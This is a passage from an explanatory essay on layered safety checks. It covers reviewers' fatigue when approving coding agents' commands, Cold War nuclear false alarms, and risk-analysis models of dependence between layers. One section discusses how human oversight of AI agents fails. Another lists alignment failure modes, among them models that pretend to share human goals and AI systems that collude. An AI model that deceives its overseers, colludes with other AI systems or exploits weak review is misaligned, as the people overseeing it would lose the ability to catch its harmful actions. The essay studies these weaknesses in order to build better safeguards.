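### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove careless review

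Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. But most of the commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects 9 of those and about 20 (2%) of the harmless ones. A careless reviewer rejects a random 3% without reading any. Both approve about 97% of prompts, but the careless reviewer will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

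Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that they don't approve everything, but users can easily dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to danger. The experiment is much better evidence because it counted how many people rejected a command known to be dangerous.

Surveys suggest that people choose where to focus their attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, though that type may have been harmless, such as reading project files. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve without close review, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main explanation.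 Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people check depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If prompts wear people out, sending them fewer cases might make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A filter gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C. After that, reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

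reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If the threshold is high, the filter lets dangerous actions through by itself. If it is low, the tired reviewer approves them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
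| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds. Turan also simulated a harmful action that arrives after 50 routine ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. If the filter is so cautious that it sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer approves the harmful one 40% of the time. If the filter sends 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and rejects it.

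Turan states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and aren't measurements of real people. If a reviewer stayed equally reliable all day, showing them everything would always work best. The curve also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 17% of dangerous commands early on. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ran a similar simulation and found that the ranking of policies changed with the assumed fatigue. It concludes more cautiously that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. A filter has to choose those prompts, and if it identifies dangerous cases poorly, showing the reviewer fewer prompts will also hide dangerous cases from them.

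Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The three agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less. Still, when reviewers can reasonably disagree about which actions are harmful, the miss rates of both layers depend on who decides.

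### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Common causes also matter for methods meant to make AI systems themselves safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven such methods would fail under the same conditions.

The seven techniques are:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
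- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among AI helpers and uses the results to train a better model.
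- Representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai then listed seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations of technique and failure mode, they argued from the literature whether the condition would threaten the technique.

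| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early on to pretend that they share human goals | 4 | 0 |
| Training on one narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
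| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share the same six failure modes, and human feedback shares five of them. These three techniques are also among the cheapest to use, but a developer who stacked them would gain less protection than three independent layers would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only the first failure mode in the table, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising pair if developers can make them work together.

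The comparison is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how likely any of the conditions is or how often two techniques would fail together if it occurred. The second estimate matters because, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a shared weakness doesn't always cause joint failures. Counting failure modes also gives equal weight to remote and likely ones. Some of the judgements are debatable even within the paper, whose text describes iterated amplification as possibly open to deception and collusion while its table marks the technique as safe from both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It is most useful as a list of conditions to test for, some of which also apply to a filter and a reviewer. For example, both are likely to struggle if judging a proposed action is hardly easier than working out the right one.

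### When someone chooses the cases

So far, we have assumed that harmful cases arrive in a fixed mix, but a fraudster can change that mix. Ghanem points out that whether two checks fail independently depends on which cases they receive as well as on the checks themselves.

In the earlier example with 900 easy and 100 hard cases, the filter and the reviewer both missed 2.3% of harmful cases. If every harmful case were hard, they would both miss 22.6%, ten times as many, even though neither layer had become worse. Someone who knew a type of case that always got past both could push the joint miss rate towards 100%. The averages of 5% and 10% from last year's tests would then be a poor guide, because they describe cases that were not chosen to defeat both layers.

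Working with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic reduced its filter's miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to find the filter's weaknesses, but it warns against the opposite mistake of reading the 7% as the rate for ordinary use. Miss rates on ordinary cases and on deliberately chosen ones measure different things, and a shop with determined fraudsters needs both. Fraudsters can also choose when to act. In the example with good and bad periods, a fraudster who acted only in bad ones would get past both layers 12.65% of the time, about nine times the yearly average.

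## Missile-warning alarms: review with minutes to decide

In missile warning, computers raise an alarm and people have minutes to decide whether to believe it. American and Soviet computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and people rejected the warnings each time. Records and memoirs are detailed enough to check what evidence those people had, and whether the fault that caused each false warning had affected that evidence too.

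In the shop, a harmful action gets through if both layers miss it. Here the dangerous error is a false alarm that people accept, because they might launch missiles in response. The same formula applies:

P(people accept a false alarm) = P(system raises one) × P(people accept it, given that the system raised it)

Officers may be good at rejecting false alarms in exercises, but a false alarm in actual operation has already got past the sensors or the computers, and whatever caused that error may also mislead the officers.

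Like the shop's reviewer, who sees only flagged cases, officers can reject a false alarm but can do little about a real attack that the sensors never report. Rejecting alarms too readily is also dangerous. After three false alarms in 1980, US defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he was determined not to let them lead anyone to ignore a real one (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

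### The minutes available

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) estimated how long the American system needed for each step. A land-based Soviet missile would arrive in 25 to 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast would arrive in 9 to 12 minutes. The table uses the longer times.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
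| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Computers classify it as a threat or not | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Radars detect the missile | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| The warning commander assesses the evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crews carry out a launch order | 3 | 3 |
| Left for the president | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

This is the same subtraction as in the shop's time budget. If crews needed six minutes to launch instead of three, the president would have 14 to 18 minutes to decide for a land-based missile and none for a submarine missile. If the president doesn't decide in time, nothing launches, but by then the attack may have destroyed some of the missiles the president could have used.

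The warning commander headed NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. Its computers sent warnings to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. If a warning looked serious, duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one by 1985.

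### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulated data somehow reached the live display. This corrects the usual explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

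Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum that White House aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The false picture went automatically to the other command centres, but SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed things that didn't fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference rejected the alarm in less than six minutes.

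These officers' judgement was independent of the failure because their evidence had not passed through the faulty display. NORAD's own staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, and began alerting forces. In another collection, the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles had appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That conflicts with Brown's figure of six minutes, and Brown had reason to make the system look good.

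Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown's account is more credible on this point because it was a top-secret report to the president, who commanded those forces.

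### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The alarms of 1980 came from a small computer at NORAD that turned warning data into messages for the other command centres. When there were no missiles, the messages should have contained only zeros, but the computer began inserting twos at random. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alarm on 3 June lasted much longer.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
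|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200, and the duty officer calls a conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
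| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Brown, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Their display boards also showed the sensors' own indications, which were blank. NORAD's missile display received its data by another route and never showed the false attack. So once again, the people who rejected the alarm had evidence the faulty part could not have altered.

Even so, ending the alert took longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive. SAC had started its bombers' engines by rule, without waiting for anyone to judge the warning, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. The rule was fairly safe because crews could switch the engines off. If this first automatic step had been irreversible, the officers' early doubts about the warning would not have helped.

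NORAD then changed its software to catch the error, but on 6 June the error recurred and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the warning, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

Popular accounts blame a 46-cent chip. The Pentagon also blamed faulty message design, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The switch removed the faulty part, but it also meant that all the centres received the same information, so a future error might appear on every screen at once. Brown added permanent voice lines so the centres could check their displays with each other.

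The most famous story from these years has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches, which stopped Brzezinski from making the call. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979. Kimball, who updated his article after the release of more documents, dates it to 3 June 1980, but still blames the simulation software that caused the earlier alarm.

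### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite-warning centre signalled an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told the next command centre that the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellites' signal in difficult lighting.

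Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain, apparently as far as the General Staff. Petrov sent only his opinion of it. In the popular version, which Kimball repeats, he instead refused to pass the alarm on.

Podvig also doubts that Petrov's decision was the only thing that prevented a war. Soviet leaders normally planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch. On a warning, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig finds no evidence that senior officers were ready to believe the alarm, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He relies mostly on memoirs and interviews because hardly any Soviet documents are available. Still, his description of the procedure makes it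 hard to argue that one wrong report from Petrov would have started a war.

Petrov had less separate evidence than the Americans. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, readings from other satellites matched the first warning. The crew could also look at the satellites' images, but Podvig writes that these did not confirm a launch, while Chatham House writes that bad weather prevented the check. An image without a missile counts against an attack only if a missile would have been visible. Even a clear image would have depended on the satellites, though not on the software.

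Petrov therefore relied heavily on his existing beliefs that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start one with so few missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. These beliefs didn't come from the satellites, so the fault could not have affected them, but they also weren't observations of what was happening that night. He later put the odds at "50/50". Podvig gives no exact time for the decision, and Chatham House estimates there were 8 to 15 minutes for checks.

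### Two kinds of sensor

The United States guards against this kind of error with dual phenomenology, the requirement that two types of sensor based on different physical effects both detect an attack. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and radars then track the missile. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander reported high confidence only if more than one type of sensor confirmed the launch.

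Sunlight may look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Radars can also make mistakes. According to the National Security Archive, a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine missile on 3 October 1979. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how Odom, apparently during the same alarm, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". An infrared satellite would have detected no rocket flame from the object. Adding sensors of the same type offers less protection than combining different types. If Chatham House is right, several Soviet satellites gave the same false warning in 1983.

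Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each falsely report an attack on one day in 1,000. If they err independently, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if they send their data through the same computers, and a fault there creates false reports from both on one day in 10,000, this will happen about once in 27 years. The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 started in the computers behind the sensors, as did a Soviet one in January 1978. In the Soviet case, a radar commander showing a visiting official how the system worked ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army's warning centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

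Two sensors also can't help when a launch is real but harmless, because both will correctly detect it. In March 1980, missiles took off near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. In 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the announcement probably never reached the radar's operators. President Yeltsin claimed to have used his nuclear briefcase that day, though Podvig thinks he probably didn't. In such cases people need to know the rocket's purpose, which neither sensor can detect.

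Waiting for the radars also takes three to seven minutes, which can be all the time available when a missile is launched from a submarine. If only one type of sensor detects a real attack, the attack remains unconfirmed.

The requirement still matters in American procedures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted military instruction from 2011 that measures warning coverage by the ability to detect missiles with both infrared and radar. The same satellites and ground stations also serve regional commanders, who accept more false reports in return for faster warnings. Hayes points out that one fault could therefore affect both strategic and regional warnings. Operators of the regional system normally have to take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis, when people are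 most ready to believe an attack is under way, a site commander may weaken this safeguard by requiring only one.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology requirement, although it has both infrared satellites and large radars. China is developing the ability to retaliate before an enemy's missiles land, and its military researchers want to merge data from different sensors into a single assessment. That assessment may be more accurate than any one sensor, but an officer who sees only the merged result can't tell when the radars have detected nothing, which is the kind of clue that showed the American alarms were false. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they can't be highly confident, because the rules are secret and they had to infer them from published research and statements.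 China could merge its data and still require separate confirmation before a launch.

### Why a perfect record proves little

After the 1980 alarms, Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent a disaster. People did reject every known false alarm, but few have been described. Marsh counts six at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, and Podvig describes three Soviet ones between 1978 and 1983. Even if people accepted a quarter of such alarms, they would have a 7.5% chance of rejecting nine in a row. By the usual 95% standard, nine rejections rule out only acceptance rates above about 28%. The alarms of 3 and 6 June also came from the same faulty computer, so they were hardly separate tests. But Podvig reports that Soviet alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so there were probably many more correct rejections than anyone has described.

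The record also has survivorship bias. If people had accepted a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. So any record we can study would probably contain only false alarms that people rejected, however reliable those people were.

There has also been no real attack to test them. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same perfect record. Low expectations of an attack certainly helped. The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

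odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before it × how many times likelier the alarm is in an attack

Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the odds of an attack were one to a million before the alarm, they are now one to a thousand, and reviewers can sensibly assume an error. If a crisis had already raised the odds to one to a thousand, the same alarm makes an attack as likely as not, and equally good reviewers with equally good equipment face a far harder decision.

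According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms might have been more dangerous during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test. Petrov's case is some evidence that people can resist this pressure, since relations were very tense in 1983. But he doubted the alarm partly because it showed so few missiles, and he would not have had that reason if the false attack had been larger.

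Podvig thinks distrust of the equipment also helped, because Soviet operators who knew how unreliable the system was recognised errors more quickly. Better equipment could weaken that distrust. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) warns that operators may come to trust a system too much because it will be right almost all the time simply by reporting no attack. If halving the number of false alarms made operators twice as likely to believe each remaining one, they would still believe as many false alarms as before.

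In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces a false order to go on alert. One obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. The incident is a rare case in which many crews separately judged the same false message, although the message was an order to prepare, not an attack warning.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Since there are too few events to estimate the risk by counting, analysts have built models. Marsh describes one by Sennott and Crissey, who assumed that an accidental war begins if people take too long to resolve an alarm. In its simplest form, the idea is:

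accidental wars per year = alarms per year × P(resolving an alarm takes longer than the time available)

Suppose there are two serious alarms a year and people need three minutes on average to resolve one. If these times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption in which most are short and a few very long, the results are:

| Time available | Share of alarms that last longer | Average interval between wars |
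|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.13% | 390 years |
| 10 minutes | 3.6% | 14 years |
| 5 minutes | 19% | 2.6 years |

In my calculation, halving the time to decide from 20 minutes to 10 makes war 28 times as likely, even though the average alarm takes only three minutes to resolve. The figures would be absurd as a forecast, but they show how much the risk depends on the rare alarms that take unusually long to resolve.

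The model's weakness is that it assumes a launch when time runs out. Marsh objects that people have to order a launch, and that Sennott and Crissey counted routine conferences as false alarms. The alert of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes without causing a war. The assumption also ignores the opposite danger that people will quickly decide a false alarm is real.

The predicted risk is higher when a common cause, such as a crisis, affects both the warning system and the people who check it. Suppose a tenth of the year is a crisis, in which alarms come five times as often and take twice as long to resolve. With 20 minutes available, the model predicts a war about every 26 years instead of every 390, and almost all of the risk comes from the crisis.

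The time available to review a warning is partly a political choice. The Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, which gave its leaders longer than the missiles' flight time to judge a warning. Falcone and colleagues propose that an American president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Both policies require weapons and communications to survive the first explosions.

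Bereanu's model, which Marsh also describes, assumes much stronger dependence. An American alarm triggers an American launch, which triggers a Soviet alarm and then a Soviet launch, so human review never interrupts the sequence. Marsh doubts that the two systems were so closely connected, but a weaker connection is plausible. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert with one of their own, an official could not promise that they wouldn't.

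Marsh's own model follows the warning step by step and keeps people in control. She concludes from it that accidental war would be much more likely if the United States launched on warning, meaning on the warning system's data alone. But the model assumes reliable computers and working communications, and leaves out human error, so it largely excludes the common causes that could defeat several safeguards together. Marsh recognises this danger elsewhere in the thesis, writing that the system's complexity protects only against isolated failures.

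## How risk analyses represent dependence between layers

Engineers who analyse chemical plants and nuclear reactors have standard ways to allow for the dependence that Marsh's model leaves out, even when they can't measure it. For the shop's 1,000 harmful proposals a year, with a filter that misses 5% and a reviewer who misses 10%, these methods give anywhere from 5 to 50 joint misses, depending mostly on what the analyst assumes about the connection between the filter and the reviewer.

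### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, comes from the chemical industry of the 1990s. An analyst takes one cause of an accident, estimates how often it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that the layer fails when the plant needs it:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

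Suppose a cooling pump stops once every ten years, an automatic shutdown fails on one demand in 100, and an operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten. An analyst expects 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years.

This is the multiplication rule again, so LOPA restricts which safeguards may appear in the product. Each has to be an independent protection layer. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper on operators' responses to alarms, lists four characteristics of a valid layer, which in practice mean roughly the following:

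- Specific: the layer can prevent this particular accident.
- Auditable: people can test it and inspect the records.
- Independent: neither the initiating event nor another layer's failure disables it.
- Dependable: it works often enough to justify the PFD that the analyst claims.

A safeguard can be in good condition and still not count as independent. In a worked example from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026), spherical tanks feed liquid to a vaporiser, and the flow stops if an operator doesn't switch away from a nearly empty tank in time. The tank has a level gauge and a low-level alarm with a yearly inspection. The analysis gives them no credit because the operator was already relying on that level reading when the mistake happened, which makes them "part of the cause". A separate level sensor with its own alarm might count, since it would leave more than 60 minutes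 to switch tanks.

*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* gives the usual credit for an operator's response to an alarm as a PFD of 0.1. That matches the shop reviewer's 10% miss rate, but the credit covers the entire response, including the alarm. A common rule of thumb also requires about 20 minutes between the alarm and the dangerous condition. According to an earlier paper by the Process Improvement Institute (2011), operators must also be physically able to act, and they are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds.

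The shop's reviewer has one minute, so the 20-minute rule, applied literally, would give the reviewer no credit. But a plant operator may have to find a fault and walk to a valve, while a refund takes 90 seconds to check, so it makes more sense to compare the time available with the time needed. The shop still fails that test unless it shortens the queue, because one minute is less than 90 seconds.

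A reviewer who acts only on the filter's alert gets no separate credit against the filter's misses, however much time they have. When the filter misses a case, there is no alert and the reviewer does nothing, so the reviewer's PFD on those cases is 1:

1,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 50 harmful actions a year

This calculation assumes that the filter blocks whatever it flags. If the filter only raises an alert and the reviewer has to stop the action, the two form a single layer that fails if either one does. Its PFD is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, which gives the same 145 harmful actions as the earlier arrangement where the reviewer could clear flagged cases. That PFD is slightly too high even for the standard credit of 0.1.

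An analyst has much better grounds for giving a second credit to a reviewer who reads every proposal without seeing the filter's label and checks the order history separately. If the analyst gives that credit, they would expect 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 harmful actions.

LOPA handles partial dependence poorly. If the reviewer reads everything but sees the filter's label, the analyst has to give the reviewer either full credit, which is too optimistic, or none, which ignores real protection. For example, the reviewer who copied 30% of the labels still caught 31.5 of the filter's 50 misses.

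The method can account for shared difficulty because each calculation covers one cause and one consequence. In the example with 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, an analyst could treat the two groups as separate scenarios and correctly calculate that both layers miss 900 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.41 × 0.55 = 23 cases. But the analyst would need to know each layer's miss rate in each scenario. Using the standard 0.1 for the reviewer in both would give an estimate of only 5.

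### The beta factor

The beta-factor model allows for partial dependence. Reliability engineers developed it for identical channels, such as two pressure sensors of the same make on one vessel. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that also disable the other, such as a technician who miscalibrates both sensors in the same way. If each channel fails with probability Q, then:

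P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The term βQ covers failures with a shared cause, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

The model needs a single Q, but the shop's filter and reviewer have different miss rates. One solution is the geometric mean, √(0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0707. Its square is 0.005, so the formula gives the familiar 5 joint misses in 1,000 when β is zero. With β = 0.1:

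P(both miss) ≈ 0.1 × 0.0707 + (0.9 × 0.0707)² = 0.0071 + 0.0040 = 0.011

That is 11 joint misses in 1,000, and 7 of them have a shared cause.

The same β matters far more for reliable equipment. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. With β = 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000. However reliable the sensors become, adding the second one can't reduce failures more than tenfold unless engineers also reduce β.

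Engineers estimate β from operating records where they can. Suppose a plant's records show 90 occasions when one sensor of a pair failed alone and 5 when both failed from the same cause. That makes 100 sensor failures, 10 of them shared, so β is 0.1.

For new designs with no such records, engineers can use a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They score the design on factors such as physical separation, differences in technology, staff training and protection from heat and moisture. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process the signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and equipment such as shut-off valves. The 0.1 in the shop's calculation is the worst value on this scale.

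The β from the checklist may still be too low for a filter and a reviewer. To reproduce the 23 joint misses in the example with easy and hard cases, β would have to be about 0.29. The checklist covers equipment such as pressure sensors, whose readings don't change because a neighboring sensor shows a normal value, whereas a reviewer may well change their mind when the filter has marked a case as harmless.

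The model can also mispredict the effect of an improvement, because it treats shared failures as a fixed fraction of all failures. Training the reviewer never to miss an easy case lowered the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, but joint misses fell only from 23 to 22.6. With β fixed at 0.29, the model predicts a fall to about 17. The training mostly removed errors that the reviewer did not share with the filter, so β rose.

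Using the geometric mean causes another problem. At β = 1 the formula predicts 71 joint misses, which is impossible because the filter misses only 50 cases in total. An analyst can avoid this by applying β to the lower of the two miss rates:

P(both miss) ≈ 0.1 × 0.05 + (0.05 − 0.005) × (0.10 − 0.005) = 0.0093

The answer falls from 11 to about 9. At β = 0.1 the choice matters little compared with the uncertainty in β, but it matters more as β rises.

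The alpha-factor model refines the beta-factor model for systems with three or more channels. The beta-factor model treats every common-cause failure as disabling all channels. The alpha factors are the shares of incidents in which exactly one channel failed, exactly two failed, and so on. Suppose a plant with three sensors has 100 incidents. One sensor fails alone in 90 of them, two fail together in 8, and all three fail in 2. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

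These incidents include 112 failures of individual sensors, of which 22 were shared, so β would be about 0.20. The beta-factor model would treat all 22 as part of triple failures, although only 6 were, so its estimate of the probability that a common cause disables all three sensors would be nearly four times too high. For a shop with only two layers, the alpha-factor and beta-factor models give the same estimate of joint misses.

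### Five levels of dependence between human tasks

THERP, the method behind the time–reliability curve, also models a person making one mistake after another, or a colleague failing to catch a mistake. The draft of its handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), reduces dependence to five levels. Each level gives the probability of failing a task when the preceding task has failed. In the table, k is the probability of failing the task in isolation, which is 10% for the shop's reviewer.

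| Level of dependence | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate on the filter's misses | Joint misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 11 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 27.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 50 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one, with a degree of dependence d between 0 and 1:

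P(second task fails, given that the first failed) = d + (1 − d) × k

The values of d are 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The formula also describes the reviewer who copies a share d of the filter's labels. High dependence (d = 1/2) is equivalent to copying half the labels, so it gives the same 27.5 joint misses.

The shop has to measure k with the filter's label hidden, because copying the label made the reviewer look more accurate in the earlier example.

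Analysts have to judge which level applies, and Swain and Guttmann admit that there are "no set rules" for telling low, moderate and high dependence apart. Under their guidelines, dependence rises when tasks are close together in time or space, when operators think of the tasks as one unit, and when the people involved have similar training and status. If two levels seem equally suitable, the analyst should choose the higher.

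They illustrate the levels with a person checking their own tax return. If the person adds up a column of figures again straight away, in the same direction, the two attempts have high dependence. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a 3 that looks like an 8 may mislead them both times. By the next day the person has probably forgotten the sums, so the arithmetic is nearly independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person may interpret it the same way however long they wait, so dependence remains high or complete.

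For the shop, an analyst might choose high dependence if the reviewer has a minute to decide and sees the same short summary as the filter, with the label beside it. The analyst might choose low or moderate dependence if the reviewer looks up the customer's history before seeing the label. Swain and Guttmann consider complete dependence between two people's actions unusual and zero dependence even rarer.

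THERP's formulas are for successive human tasks, so applying them to a filter followed by a reviewer is an analogy. The mathematics still applies, because if the filter's miss can only make the reviewer more likely to miss, the reviewer's miss rate on those cases must lie between 10% and 100%, and d gives its position in that range. Swain and Guttmann also mention dependence between events in a system and people's reactions to them, although one of their worked examples assumes no dependence between equipment failures and human errors.

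The guidelines for choosing a level of dependence are harder to transfer to an automated filter. A program doesn't have the same status or training as an employee, and it may make quite different mistakes. The analyst has to ask other questions, such as whether both layers use the same information, whether the reviewer sees the filter's label, and whether past reviewers' decisions trained the filter. Swain and Guttmann also left negative dependence out of the model because they considered it rare, so the model doesn't cover a reviewer who is unusually good at the filter's hard cases.

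### Where THERP's numbers came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d to give believable answers. They considered spacing the levels on a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks that each fail 3 times in 1,000, low dependence would have given a joint failure probability of only 4 in 100,000, which they thought unrealistically small. They had also tried values of about 25%, 50% and 75%, but for two tasks that each fail once in 100, going from zero to low dependence made joint failure 25 times as likely, which they thought was too large an increase.

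An American reactor safety study of 1975 had defined moderate dependence differently, as the geometric mean of the joint probabilities at zero and complete dependence. For the shop this would be √(0.005 × 0.05) = 0.016, or 16 joint misses instead of the 11 in the table for the same label. Swain and Guttmann were open about how much they had guessed and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations".

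More than forty years later, analysts still use the same values. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of them from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated d ranged from about 0.20 to 1, above the values for low and moderate dependence.

That is weak evidence that the standard values are too low. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, so one joint failure more or fewer would have changed the estimate considerably. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, which also makes low estimates unlikely. Yang and Park also took k from SPAR-H instead of measuring it, because they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action in the experiment.

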